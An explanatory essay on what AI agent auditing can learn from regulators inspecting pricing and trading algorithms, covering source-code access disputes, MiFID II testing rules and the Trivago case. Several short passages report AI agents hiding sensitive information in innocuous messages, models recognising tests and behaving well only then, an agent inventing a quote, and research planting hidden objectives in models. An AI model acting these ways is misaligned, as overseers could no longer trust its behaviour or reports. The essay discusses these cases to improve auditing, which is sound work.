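# What AI agent auditing can learn from regulators testing pricing and trading algorithms

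## What auditors of pricing algorithms, trading algorithms and AI agents look for

Software sets many of the prices that shoppers see and sends many of the orders that reach stock exchanges. Two kinds of public body inspect this software: competition authorities, which enforce the laws against cartels and the abuse of market power, and financial regulators, which supervise trading firms and exchanges. Their officials have read source code, run simulations and examined price records. That experience is relevant to the newer problem of auditing AI agents, which are systems built on a general-purpose AI model that use tools to pursue a goal over many steps with little human direction.

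In an audit, someone outside the team that built or runs a system examines it and judges it against a stated standard. *Algorithmic Competition* (2023), an OECD background note for competition officials, uses "algorithmic auditing" more broadly, for almost any way of reviewing an algorithm. The narrower sense matters because a firm that checks its own software has an interest in the result.

### How the software reaches a decision

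A pricing algorithm is software that sets or recommends the price of a product or service. The simplest kind follows fixed rules. A shop might tell its software to take the lowest price among three rivals, subtract one euro, and never go below cost plus five per cent. If the rivals charge €50, €52 and €55 for an item that cost the shop €40, the software charges €49. Real systems can be this simple. In *Algorithmic competition* (2023), the Danish Competition and Consumer Authority describes asking a digital platform for its pricing code and finding that it multiplied a few parameters. It also describes an electronics retailer whose software scanned rivals' prices and changed the retailer's own, online and in shops, up to 12 times a day.

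A learning algorithm contains no such rule. Its programmer supplies a goal, usually profit, and a trial-and-error procedure known as reinforcement learning. Suppose the software estimates that a price of €49 brings a daily profit of €100 and a price of €51 brings €90. It usually charges €49 but occasionally tries €51, and on one such day it makes €150. The software then moves its estimate for €51 part of the way towards that result. With a learning rate of 0.1, the new estimate is 90 + 0.1 × (150 − 90) = €96. A second €150 day raises it to €101.40, above the estimate for €49, so €51 becomes the usual price. Q-learning, the method used in most early pricing experiments, also counts the profit expected on later days, so it can settle on a high price because of how rivals respond to that price.

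Someone who reads this program can find the updating procedure but not the reason it charges €51. *Algorithms and Competition* (2019), by the French and German competition authorities (the Autorité de la concurrence and the Bundeskartellamt), calls an algorithm "descriptive" if a person can work out its strategy from the code or a description of it, and "black-box" if a person can hardly do so.

Algorithmic trading is trading in which software decides at least one parameter of an order, such as its timing, price or quantity. The legal definition comes from MiFID II, the EU directive on financial markets. FIA (2015), a trade association for the derivatives industry, quotes it as covering software that works "with limited or no human intervention" and excluding programs that only route orders to an exchange. ESMA (2026), the EU's markets regulator, interpreted the definition broadly in a February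 2026 briefing for national supervisors. According to JD Supra's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading in the EU*, trading is algorithmic if software sets any single parameter, even where humans intervene.

High-frequency trading is algorithmic trading that sends, changes and cancels large numbers of orders at very high speed. The UK Financial Conduct Authority's glossary entry *high-frequency algorithmic trading technique* lists three features: infrastructure that reduces delay, no human decision on individual orders, and a high rate of messages within the day. Better Regulation's *Article 19 High frequency algorithmic trading technique* gives one British threshold for that rate, an average of two messages per second in a single instrument. Suppose a program offers to buy a share at €9.99 and sell it at €10.01, earning two cents when both orders are filled. Several large buy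 orders arrive at once. The program treats them as a sign that the price is rising, cancels both quotes and posts new ones two cents higher, all within a thousandth of a second.

An AI agent starts from an instruction in ordinary language, such as a request to book a plumber for Thursday for less than €150. The agent searches, finds that the first plumber has no free slot, writes to a second, receives a quote of €170, and tries a third. Gradient Institute, in *New report examines risks and controls for AI agents interacting*, says that an agent differs from a chatbot because it responds to the outcomes of its own actions as well as to a user's prompts. A pricing algorithm returns a number, which an economist can compare with a competitive price. An agent may return an email, a payment or a deleted file, so an auditor has no single measure for judging its output.

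### Collusion, and why the law asks for an agreement

Most competition cases about algorithms so far concern platforms that favour their own products in rankings. With pricing software, the main worry is collusion. Economists describe collusion as a scheme of reward and punishment in which rivals keep prices above the competitive level and soon punish any firm that undercuts the others.

Explicit collusion rests on an agreement. In 2016 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found that two poster sellers had agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon and had used pricing software to carry out the agreement. The CMA revisits the case in *AI and collusion* (2026). Tacit collusion leads to similar prices without an agreement. For example, two petrol stations on the same road might each use software that matches any price cut within minutes. Neither station would gain customers by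 cutting its price, so neither does.

The poster sellers broke the law, but the petrol stations would not have. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements and "concerted practices", a looser category in which firms knowingly replace competition with practical cooperation through direct or indirect contact. It leaves firms free, in the words of the EU's Court of Justice, to "adapt themselves intelligently" to what their competitors do and are likely to do. UK law draws a similar line, and the law firm Goodwin (2026) says competition law in general has historically required an agreement or concerted practice.

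The requirement of an agreement follows from how competition works. A shop that matches a rival's price cut is competing, and one that holds its price because its rival has done so is doing much the same thing, since it too is responding to a price it has seen. A law against holding the price would have to forbid shops from looking at rivals' prices or tell them what to charge. The legal scholar Michal Gal, whom the Autorité de la concurrence and Bundeskartellamt cite, warns that forcing algorithms to ignore competitors' potential moves "may well undermine competition". An agreement, by contrast, is a specific act that a court can condemn and forbid in future.

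The objection is that customers pay the higher price whether or not the coordination is lawful, and software may make lawful coordination easier. Researchers have seen learning algorithms reach high prices in simulated markets, and there is some evidence from real ones. The OECD recounts a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues. Where two stations competed locally, margins rose by 28 per cent once both had adopted pricing software, but prices did not change at stations with no local rival. An earlier version of the study, which the CMA describes in *Algorithms* (2021), found that margins began to rise only about a year after adoption, which suggests that the software had learned to coordinate. In 2023, however, the OECD's staff knew of no enforcement case against autonomous tacit collusion.

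Some jurisdictions can act on less proof, or are considering whether to. The CMA can use a market investigation to remedy coordination without establishing that the firms had a common understanding. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, Mexico's authority was considering in May 2026 whether to hold software providers liable for failing to prevent collusion, even without proof of intent.

Elsewhere, an auditor must show both that prices are too high and that the firms or their software were in contact, and software can make contact hard to identify. For example, an algorithm that raises a price for a few seconds in the middle of the night may be experimenting while few customers are awake, or it may be signalling to rivals' algorithms. The French and German authorities conclude that only the facts of the case can settle which. AI agents can also communicate in ways that pricing algorithms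 do not. The CMA cites an experiment by Motwani and colleagues in which agents instructed not to share sensitive information learned to hide it in a harmless-looking message about the weather.

Agents that are not pricing tools can also raise the problem. Bristows, another law firm, reports that the Danish authority issued a formal warning in May 2026 over an AI accounting assistant that benchmarked its users' fees. In one example, the assistant suggested that Copenhagen carpenters who charged less than the local average should raise their prices.

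### Disorderly markets, manipulation and the harms of agents

Financial regulators look for two other harms. One is a disorderly market, in which prices move sharply or trading breaks down for reasons unrelated to what the assets are worth. In the flash crash of 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes. In 2012 a faulty program at the broker Knight Capital flooded the market with unintended orders. Another flash crash hit Nordic stock markets in 2022. Two years later, ESMA and national regulators examined trading firms' pre-trade controls, the automatic checks that block an order before it reaches the market. According to the law firm Linklaters, these controls are meant to stop erroneous orders and malfunctions that could trigger disorder.

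Manipulation means trading or placing orders in a way that gives others a false picture of supply, demand or price. In spoofing, for instance, a trader posts large buy orders, waits for the price to rise, sells, and cancels the buy orders before anyone can fill them. Honest high-frequency firms also cancel most of their orders, so an auditor cannot identify spoofing from cancellations alone. As with collusion, the auditor has to establish the purpose of the conduct.

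Disorder, by contrast, can result from a programming error alone. A regulator can cap the size of an order without first proving that anyone meant harm. This helps explain why finance has rules that apply before an algorithm trades, while competition authorities mostly investigate afterwards.

Auditors of AI agents have no equally short list of harms to look for. An agent may leak a document, mislead a customer or spend money without permission, and whether an action is harmful depends on what the user authorised. The failures most similar to collusion and flash crashes emerge when agents from different organisations interact. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), from the Australian AI Safety Institute, is about these failures.

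### Five methods of inspection

The Danish Competition and Consumer Authority distinguishes three ways to investigate an algorithm: inspecting the code, simulating its output and analysing its actual output. Financial regulators also supervise the tests and controls that firms run on their own algorithms, and require firms or algorithms to register. These methods differ mainly in who chooses the inputs.

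| Method | Who runs the algorithm, and on what | What the regulator obtains |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting code | Nobody has to run it | Source code, design documents, engineers' explanations |
| Simulating output | The regulator, or the firm at its request, on inputs the regulator picks | Responses to chosen cases |
| Analysing actual output | The firm, on real customers or markets | Records of real prices, rankings or orders |
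| Supervising the firm's tests and controls | The firm, on inputs the firm picks | Test results and evidence that limits work |
| Registration | Nobody has to run it | The identity of a firm or algorithm, and sometimes a power to refuse entry |

Auditors can read code to learn what a programmer instructed the software to do, but they learn less about how it will behave among real customers and rivals. The CMA notes that harmful programs survive even in open-source software that anyone can read. Collusion is especially hard to detect by inspecting code, because it may result from the interaction of several algorithms, none of which contains an instruction to collude.

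Simulated inputs let an investigator change one detail at a time and watch the response. But testing can distort the result. Software that learns from demand may raise the price of a product because an investigator keeps searching for it. Investigators can avoid the artificial setting by studying actual output, which they can collect from outside, by copying data from web pages or sending in mystery shoppers, or demand from the firm. The European Commission analysed about 1.7 billion search queries for its case against Google's shopping service. Such records show what happened but may not show why. The French and German authorities list a fourth approach, comparing an opaque algorithm with a simpler one that imitates it. In practice, this is a way to interpret outputs the investigator already has.

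When regulators supervise a firm's own tests, the firm does most of the work. ESMA's 2026 briefing, for example, covers testing, governance, outsourcing and pre-trade controls. Registration places the fewest requirements on the algorithm and the most on its owner. MiFID II, as reproduced in Eurlexa (2022), exempts certain firms that trade only on their own account from authorisation, unless they use a high-frequency technique.

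### Two meanings of "sandbox"

The Autorité de la concurrence and Bundeskartellamt use "sandbox" as software engineers do, to mean an isolated test environment where a system can run without real effects. An authority installs a replica of the algorithm there and feeds it inputs. If the algorithm learns, the authority can freeze its parameters. If the authority suspects collusion between several firms' algorithms, it may have to test them together in an environment it controls. The firms could not safely do this themselves, because a joint test of competing pricing algorithms might amount to unlawful communication.

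A regulatory sandbox is a scheme in which a firm tries out a product under supervision, often with some rules relaxed. The FCA opened one in 2016, and more than 800 businesses have used it to try products on real consumers in the live market. Unlike tests in a test environment, these trials have real effects. A regulatory sandbox also doesn't have to involve software. Greece's competition authority runs one for business plans that promote sustainable development. So a regulator can announce "a sandbox for AI" without anyone having tested an AI system.

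### When a method counts as having worked

The first criterion is that a method found or prevented harm. Detection is easier to prove than prevention, because there is no record of a crash that didn't happen. Any estimate of how many accidents, if any, a rule requiring controls has prevented must rely on blocked orders, near misses, and comparisons with firms or periods without the rule.

An audit method must also be hard to game. Firms that know how an authority screens prices can disguise a cartel, and the French and German authorities expect algorithms to help firms do this. An AI agent could itself game a test if it has evaluation awareness, the ability to recognise that it is being tested, because it could then behave well only during the test.

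The regulator must also have enough staff to use the audit method. The OECD reports that 11 of 35 surveyed competition authorities had a data unit at the end of 2019, and 19 of 32 in 2022. The units are small, with data scientists making up 6 per cent of the CMA's non-administrative competition staff and 1 per cent of the French authority's. Units of that size can handle few cases if the method depends on specialists reading code line by line.

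Protecting secrets matters because an algorithm may be most of what a digital firm has to sell, and a leak would hand it to competitors. But authorities black out much of what they learned about an algorithm when they publish a decision, so other auditors cannot easily check or copy their work.

Finally, the method has to survive legal and political challenge. Lawyers may argue that behaviour in a test environment proves nothing about a real market. The standard of proof can also depend on the penalty. In Germany, for example, evidence for a fine has to meet criminal-law standards. A proposed inspection power may never be adopted if the industry persuades politicians or commissioners that inspection would cost more than the harm it is meant to prevent.

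## Demanding the source code

An authority that wants to know how an algorithm works can ask its owner for the source code, parameters, training data and documentation. Source code is the instructions that programmers write for a computer. Parameters are the numbers that the program uses as it runs. Training data are the records that a learning algorithm uses to form its estimates. Documentation includes design notes, test reports and the history of changes.

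"Code access" can mean several things, and a narrow request may miss what matters. For example, a shop's software may always undercut the cheapest rival by subtracting a stored number from that rival's price, with the number kept in a separate file. An official who has only the program can tell that the shop undercuts its rivals, but not by how much.

The main American dispute over access to trading algorithms was about which legal route the regulator should use. Under a standing right to inspect, a firm must keep the material ready, and officials may look at it whenever they like. With a special request, officials must decide each time to ask for the material, but the firm has no formal chance to contest the request. A subpoena is a legal order to produce evidence, usually in an investigation, and the recipient can challenge its scope or claim legal privilege.

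### Regulation Automated Trading

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates US futures markets. It began consulting on automated trading in 2013, after the flash crash and the failure at Knight Capital, which lost more than $460 million. Its commissioners then voted unanimously to publish *Regulation Automated Trading* (2015), a proposal that covered pre-trade controls, testing, monitoring and the registration of some trading firms.

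One item on testing and development required each firm to keep a "source code repository" containing all the code it used in live trading, with a record of who made each material change, when and why. The firm also had to keep the code under rule 1.31, the CFTC's general rule on business records. That cross-reference caused much of the trouble because, as LexBlog explains, records under rule 1.31 are open to any representative of the CFTC or the Department of Justice, and firms must produce them promptly. Commissioner J. Christopher Giancarlo complained, in remarks published by the CFTC, that officials could inspect the code "at any time for any reason".

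Better Markets, a campaign group that supported the clause, argued that without the code, regulators would face the "impossible task" of reconstructing a manipulative algorithm from market data. Parts of the industry, including the hedge fund association MFA, accepted a duty to preserve code. MFA was willing to have firms keep old versions and track material changes, but it objected to a "repository".

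Most of the opposition concerned access. Crowell & Moring's *Flash Crash Fears Subvert Trade Secret Protection of Source Code* (2016) describes source code as usually an automated trader's most valuable asset. Commenters feared hackers would steal it from government servers, and some thought inspection under rule 1.31 would violate the Constitution. Others doubted the CFTC had the staff to understand what it received.

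Several commenters also said that code alone would not explain a trading incident. Suppose a program sells 5,000 contracts in a second, and its code contains a rule to sell when the price falls by one per cent. An investigator still has to find out whether the price really fell, a faulty data feed reported a fall, or someone changed the threshold that morning. The investigator can find this out from log files, which record what the system received and did as it ran.

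In November 2016 the commissioners voted 2–1 for a revised version. The CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading* (2016) said that the agency had never meant firms to send it all their code routinely, and removed source code from rule 1.31. Officials would need a subpoena or a "special call" to get the code, and the commissioners would have to approve either one. Subpoenas would be used to investigate suspected offences, and special calls for market oversight, for instance after a strange price movement that nobody had yet linked to an offence.

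The revision also addressed the complaint about context. Firms would have to keep source code, records of changes and log files for five years, but would not have to create logs they did not already produce. The definition of source code now included configuration files, parameters and logic built into chips. It excluded general tools such as Microsoft Excel, because one commenter had asked whether a trader's spreadsheet might require Microsoft to disclose its own code.

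Firms that bought their software were harder to cover, since suppliers don't normally show customers the code. Such a firm could meet the testing requirements by getting a certificate from its supplier and checking that it was accurate. But if the CFTC asked for the code, the firm was still responsible for producing it.

### The case against the special call

Mondaq's *CFTC Revises Reg AT Proposal* reports that defenders of the revision saw it as a large concession, arguing that staff normally needed neither a subpoena nor a vote by the commissioners to see any record a firm had to keep. The industry was not satisfied. In Markets Media's *CFTC Source Code Proposal Raises Grave Concerns*, Walt Lukken, the head of FIA, supported stronger risk controls but insisted on a subpoena for source code.

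*Statement of Dissent by Commissioner J. Christopher Giancarlo* (2016) gave the fullest version of the objection. The CFTC could already obtain code by subpoena, so in Giancarlo's view the special call only deprived the owner of a say. It would not be faster, because both routes needed a vote of the commissioners. Nothing in the rule stopped the oversight staff from passing code to the enforcement staff, who would then have it without a subpoena.

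The point about speed is a good one, but it doesn't fully answer the CFTC. Subpoenas are used in formal investigations, and the agency wanted to look at code before it suspected anyone of an offence. An extra vote doesn't settle whether a regulator should be able to do that, because the answer depends on what supervision is for.

The two sides' positions on leaks were closer than they sounded. The CFTC pointed to laws under which officials could already be dismissed, fined or imprisoned for disclosing secrets. Giancarlo replied that these laws had not prevented breaches elsewhere in government, including the theft of 21.5 million personnel records from the Office of Personnel Management. He wanted the rule itself to require officials to read code only on the owner's premises or on computers without an internet connection, and to return it afterwards. The CFTC had mentioned on-site inspection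 and offline computers as options for its staff, but had not written them into the rule.

Giancarlo also warned that the rule would set a precedent. Other American agencies might ask for the code of phones, search engines and driverless cars, and the United States could hardly oppose Chinese demands for its technology firms' code if it made similar demands at home. He expected a court challenge based on due process and the protection against unreasonable searches. The CFTC never adopted the rule, so no court ruled on it.

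### Withdrawal and the principles that followed

The proposal made no progress while Giancarlo chaired the agency from 2017 to 2019. In June 2020, under his successor, Heath Tarbert, the commissioners voted 3–2 to abandon it. The CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020) also ruled out future proposals that would compel firms to disclose source code without a subpoena. Commissioner Brian Quintenz, who voted with the majority, called the earlier attempt "likely unconstitutional".

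Neither of the two commissioners who voted against withdrawal defended the code clause. Dan Berkovitz conceded that parts of the proposal "may have been a bridge too far", but saw value in its attempt to identify and control risks. Rostin Behnam said that disliking one or a few ideas was no reason to throw away the rest. Firms had opposed the registration of traders and the detailed list of controls as well as the code clause, and the majority rejected all three, so the code clause alone does not explain the withdrawal.

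In December 2020 the commissioners adopted three principles in place of the detailed rules, by a vote of 4–1 (Sullivan & Cromwell, *CFTC Electronic Trading Rules*, 2020). The CFTC's *Electronic Trading Risk Principles* (2021) require exchanges to have rules to prevent, detect and mitigate disruptions from electronic trading, to put controls on all electronic orders, and to notify the CFTC of significant disruptions. The principles give the agency no new access to anyone's code.

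Berkovitz (2020), in *Statement of Commissioner Dan M. Berkovitz Regarding Risk Principles for Electronic Trading*, supported the principles as "an incremental step". Behnam (2020), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rostin Behnam Regarding Electronic Trading Risk Principles*, thought they merely wrote down what exchanges already did. He noted that the oil price fell below zero in April 2020, triggering automatic controls of the kind the abandoned proposal had discussed. He added that the agency withdrew the proposal before its staff could study how those controls performed.

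So the CFTC never tried routine access to source code. The episode is good evidence of how strongly trading firms will resist such access, but it provides very little information about what inspectors would have found.

### Descriptions of strategies in Germany and the EU

Germany had already chosen a less intrusive power. *Translation of the main provisions of the High Frequency Trading Act* (2014), published by the German financial regulator BaFin, sets out a 2013 law that lets exchange supervisors demand, at any time, a description of a firm's algorithmic trading strategies and the system's parameters and limits. BaFin has a similar power when evidence indicates that it needs the information to monitor compliance, and it can also ask how the firm tested its systems. Firms must document every change to a trading algorithm. Exchange supervisors can prohibit a strategy if necessary.

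MiFID II extended this approach across the EU. Article 17 lets national supervisors ask investment firms for a description of their strategies, parameters, controls and tests, regularly or on a one-off basis. Supervisors may also request "further information" about the algorithms and systems at any time. The article doesn't mention source code, although a supervisor might argue that "further information" includes it.

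Officials can read a description without being programmers, and a thief would learn less from it than from the source code. One software supplier, TT, had told the CFTC that the agency could understand how technology functions without seeing its source code.

Because the firm writes the description, it may leave something out or be honestly mistaken about what the software does. A description written by Knight Capital before its failure in 2012 would not have included the software's potential to flood the market with unintended orders. A supervisor can discover that sort of mistake only by comparing the description with the code, test results or a record of real trading.

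### Code as evidence in two cases

Code has been more useful when investigators already had a specific allegation. In April 2015 the US Department of Justice announced that David Topkins, a former executive of a company that sold posters on Amazon, would plead guilty to fixing prices. According to the charge, he and other sellers agreed on prices for certain posters and adopted pricing algorithms to coordinate price changes, and he wrote code that instructed his company's software to follow the agreement.

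That code is about as clear as evidence from an algorithm can be, because a programmer deliberately wrote it to carry out the agreement. But the offence was the agreement, and the charge also relied on communications between the sellers. Because Topkins pleaded guilty, no court had to decide how much the code proved by itself.

An Australian case went further. Trivago, a hotel comparison website, advertised on television that it made it easy "to find the ideal hotel for the best price". For each hotel, it displayed one offer in large green type, called the Top Position Offer. The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) sued in August 2018, alleging that Trivago misled consumers about how it chose that offer.

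Both sides hired computer scientists. The Federal Court of Australia records that these experts had source code, written descriptions and pseudocode (an informal outline of a program). They had to explain how the algorithm chose the top offer, which factors influenced the choice, how much each factor counted, and whether the algorithm filtered out some offers altogether.

Some of these questions had clear answers. Trivago's algorithm did not use non-price features of an offer, such as free breakfast, to calculate the offer's score. In a passage quoted by HWL Ebsworth, the court described the fee that a booking site paid Trivago for each click as "a very significant factor". The website also hid offers from booking sites whose fee fell below a minimum, so the cheapest room sometimes did not appear, according to SCL's *The Deceptive Algorithm in Court*.

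The best-known finding, on which the experts agreed, was that in 66.8 per cent of listings Trivago had given the top position to a more expensive offer when a cheaper one was available. They could not have obtained that figure from the code alone, because it depended on data about the prices and fees that booking sites actually submitted. Even with access that most outside auditors lack, the experts still disagreed substantially about how much the different inputs contributed (K&L Gates, *Trivago Shows You All the Different Prices*, 2020).

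The court ruled against Trivago in January 2020, and the company's appeal failed (ACCC, *Trivago loses appeal after misleading consumers over hotel ads*). In April 2022, the Federal Court of Australia ordered Trivago to pay A$44.7 million in penalties (*Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Trivago N.V. (No 2)*, 2022; ACCC, *Trivago to pay $44.7 million in penalties for misleading consumers*).

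The method worked here because the allegation was narrow. Trivago had told the public how it selected offers, and the experts could compare that claim with the selection rule and its results. The court also kept the technical details confidential, so the case partly addresses the fear that any inspection will expose a firm's secrets. But the penalty came more than three and a half years after the lawsuit was filed.

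### What the code of a learning algorithm leaves out

Trivago's experts were looking for factors in a ranking. An investigator who suspects tacit collusion between learning algorithms has a harder task, as a small example shows.

Two shops sell the same item, which costs each of them €2. Two customers come every day. Both buy from the cheaper shop, or one buys from each if the prices are equal. Each shop can charge €8 or €7. If both charge €8, each earns €6 a day, and if both charge €7, each earns €5. A shop that charges €7 while its rival charges €8 earns €10, and the rival earns nothing.

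Both shops run the same Q-learning program. It remembers only whether both shops charged €8 yesterday, estimates the long-run profit from each price in each situation, and usually charges the price with the higher estimate. After each day it corrects the estimate for the price it used:

new estimate = old estimate + 0.1 × (today's profit + 0.9 × best estimate for tomorrow's situation − old estimate)

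The 0.9 means that the program counts a euro tomorrow as 90 cents today. These instructions contain no reference to an agreement, a rival's interests or a punishment. Yet the estimates can settle in two quite different ways.

| Yesterday | Price today | Estimate if the shops collude | Estimate if the shops compete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both charged €8 | €8 | €60 | €45 |
| Both charged €8 | €7 | €55 | €50 |
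| Anything else | €8 | €45 | €45 |
| Anything else | €7 | €50 | €50 |

If both colluding shops charged €8 the day before, keeping that price earns each shop €6 a day indefinitely, which is worth 6 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = €60. Undercutting the rival earns €10 at once, but from the next day both shops charge €7, which is worth 0.9 × 50 = €45. The total is €55, so neither shop undercuts the other. The competing shops charge €7 every day. All four shops run identical code, and the colluding pair differs from the competing pair in two estimates.

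An official who asked for parameters as well as code could find the difference here, because each program holds only four estimates. If the shops could choose among 15 prices and remembered exactly what each had charged the day before, each program would hold 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 estimates. Even a full set of estimates would not be enough to predict the price, because the price also depends on what the rival does. A colluding program facing a rival that always charges €7 will charge €7 too. And if the program continues to learn, its estimates may change after the official has left.

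Reading the code can therefore show whether a programmer wrote in a rule such as "rank by fee", but not which of these outcomes a learning system will reach. A description of the kind MiFID II provides for would have the same gap. The shops could truthfully report that their software learns by trial and error to maximise profit, and the supervisor would still not know which outcome to expect.

### Weights, prompts and permissions

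An AI agent also runs on ordinary software, which passes messages between a model and its tools. An auditor can read this software, but the agent's behaviour depends mostly on the model's weights (the billions of numbers that training adjusts), the prompt (the written instructions) and the tool permissions (which determine what the agent can read, send, buy or delete).

An auditor can read an agent's prompts and permissions much like the code of a rule-based algorithm. If the plumber-booking agent's payment tool rejects any sum above €150, an auditor can confirm from a few lines of code that the agent cannot make a single payment of €170. But the auditor will not find a line that shows whether the agent might invent a cheaper quote to bargain with the plumber, because that depends on the weights, which nobody can read as text.

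The EU's 2024 AI Act gives public authorities access to some of this material. For systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants, national authorities can obtain documentation and training data. They can demand source code only if they need it to assess compliance and have exhausted other checks or found them insufficient. For general-purpose models, the European Commission can request access through a programming interface or other technical means, "including source code". A programming interface lets its experts send the model inputs and collect the outputs. The Commission must give its reasons for a request, and it can fine a company that refuses.

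In the terms of the American dispute, these are special requests, and source code is close to a last resort. The CFTC's definition of source code included parameters, but the Act does not define the term, so a European official who wanted a model's weights would probably have to rely on the Act's wording about other technical means. The Commission's power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models began only in August 2026, so it is too early to judge this kind of access by its results.

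*Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues that auditors who have a model's weights can search more efficiently for inputs that cause failures, examine the model's internal activity, and retrain it slightly to see whether a hidden ability emerges.

An experiment at Anthropic supports them up to a point. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to investigate it. Three teams had the weights and the training data, and all three discovered the aim. The fourth team could only send prompts to the model and failed to find it. Since the successful teams had both kinds of access, the result does not show how much the weights contributed.

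Later work gives more reason for caution. Sheshadri and colleagues, in *AuditBench* (2026), planted hidden behaviours in 56 models and had an AI investigator look for them with various tools. Tools that examined the models' internals sometimes helped, but the investigator did best with tools that only sent prompts.

Brunnermeier (2026) doubts that inspecting an AI agent's internals can ever be enough. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, a paper for the Federal Reserve's Jackson Hole symposium, the economist distinguishes asymmetric information, where one party knows a fact that the other doesn't but both could understand it, from what he calls asymmetric understanding, where an AI agent acts on a decision rule that people cannot translate into their own concepts. In the second case, a supervisor would still not know why the agent sold even if the firm disclosed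 everything it has.

In his introduction, Brunnermeier says that people cannot interpret the rule "even in principle". He makes a weaker claim when he discusses the computer science: engineers can record a model's inputs, internal activity and outputs, but current methods often cannot turn these records into a faithful explanation of a complex decision. He adds that explainability is a matter of degree, and he presents the paper as a speculative look at extreme scenarios. The weaker claim fits the evidence better. Auditors have found hidden aims in models, though researchers had planted those aims and so knew there was something to find.

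### Whether code access would work for AI agents

An argument for giving auditors of AI agents this kind of access needs four premises.

1. Part of what governs an agent is in a form that people can read. One can object that a prompt is only an instruction, and that a model may fail to follow it. That is true of prompts, but much less so of permissions, because ordinary software enforces them whatever the model produces.

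2. Auditors with inside access find problems that they would otherwise miss. The experiment with four teams supports this, while *AuditBench* suggests that prompting alone can do as well or better. Training data may be the more valuable part, since an auditor can search them for signs of what a developer rewarded.

3. Auditors can judge what they find against a standard. Brunnermeier's argument counts against this premise if the auditor needs a full explanation of the agent's decisions. The Australian court did not need one. It had to know which factors Trivago's algorithm used and how often a dearer offer won, and it could decide the case although the experts disagreed about the rest. An auditor could similarly investigate whether a developer trained a shopping agent to favour sponsors, but could not establish from the weights that the agent will never deceive a customer.

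4. A regulator can obtain the material without exposing the owner's secrets. The CFTC could not persuade trading firms of this, and AI developers have more to lose, since a thief who copies a model's weights can run the model without its safeguards. There is also the problem of bought-in software. A company that builds an agent on another developer's model usually cannot hand over the weights, so the regulator has to approach the developer, as the AI Act allows. Inspection on the developer's premises would reduce the risk of theft, provided that the rule requires it and does not leave it to the discretion of officials.

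The case for demanding disclosure is strongest for the readable parts of an agent and weakest for the weights. A regulator could therefore routinely ask for prompts, permissions and an account of the training, much as European supervisors can ask for trading strategies and their parameters. It could ask for access to the weights only when there is a specific allegation, and use that access mainly to run experiments on the model.

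## Making firms test and limit their own algorithms

While the CFTC argued with the industry over source code, other financial regulators settled on a method that does not depend on it. Each trading firm must test its own algorithms, limit what they can do, and keep evidence of both. The supervisor inspects the tests and limits, and usually does not need to examine the algorithm itself.

When firms test and limit their own algorithms, they can keep their code secret and supervisors don't have to read it. But supervisors then learn about the algorithms mainly from the firms that profit from them.

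### Tests before and after launch

The most detailed version of the method is RTS 6, the MiFID II regulation on testing and controlling algorithms. RTS 6, formally the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), has applied since January 2018, and the UK kept it after leaving the EU.

A firm must first set out how it develops and tests its software. Senior managers name a person who must authorise every launch and every substantial update. The firm then runs conformance tests, which check that its software sends and receives data correctly when connected to the exchange's systems. A conformance test should reveal, for example, that the firm's program reads prices sent in cents as euros, but it will not reveal whether the program's trading strategy is dangerous. The firm must repeat the test before a material update to its software and whenever the exchange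 makes a material change to its systems.

The firm tests the algorithm in an environment separate from its live systems. The tests must show that the algorithm does nothing unintended, still works in a stressed market and can be switched off. The firm may rent the test environment from an exchange or a software supplier, but it remains responsible for the testing.

A test environment cannot fully reproduce how other traders will react, so RTS 6 also requires firms to set limits before they launch an algorithm. These limits cover the number of instruments and exchanges, the price, value and number of orders, and the positions the algorithm may build up. For example, a new algorithm might start by trading the shares of five companies on one exchange, with orders of no more than €10,000.

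Once a year, the firm assesses all its trading algorithms and its compliance with the rules. Its risk managers write a validation report, internal auditors (if the firm has any) check it, and senior managers approve it. The firm must then correct any deficiencies.

The annual assessment includes a stress test. The firm checks that its systems can cope with twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest volume of trading it handled in the previous six months. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) acknowledges that trades are harder to simulate than messages, because the test has to cover everything from creating an order to processing the completed trade. ESMA therefore expects only "a reasonable level of assurance" on trading volume. Both tests measure capacity, so a system could pass them even if it made bad trading decisions.

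### Pre-trade controls and kill switches

Every order must also pass automatic checks on its way to the exchange, regardless of why the algorithm placed it. RTS 6 requires a price collar, which blocks orders too far from a reference price, and limits on an order's value, the number of shares in it and the number of messages the firm sends. Suppose a share trades at €20, and a firm sets a collar of 5 per cent and a maximum order value of €1 million. An order for 80,000 shares at €20 is worth €1.6 million, so the software blocks it. It also blocks an order for 1,000 shares at €22, which is 10 per cent above the market price.

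Another control disables the trading system after a strategy has run a set number of times, until a designated member of staff turns it back on. A firm can still send an order that its controls have blocked, but only in exceptional cases, after the risk managers have verified it and a designated person has authorised it. RTS 6 lets each firm choose its own limits, so two firms can set very different maximum order values.

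While an algorithm trades, both the trader in charge and someone independent of that trader must monitor it, with alerts that arrive within five seconds of an event. The firm must also have a kill switch that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders, though it cannot reverse completed trades. The firm must therefore know which algorithm and which trader sent each order.

Exchanges also have circuit breakers, which pause trading in a share or a whole market after a sharp price movement. Unlike a kill switch, which stops one firm, a circuit breaker stops everyone, including firms whose software is working properly.

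The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, had already adopted a shorter rule in November 2010, six months after the flash crash. Its Market Access Rule requires brokers with direct access to exchanges to have controls that block orders that exceed a preset credit or capital threshold, have an erroneous price or size, or look like duplicates. Each broker must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule.

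### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

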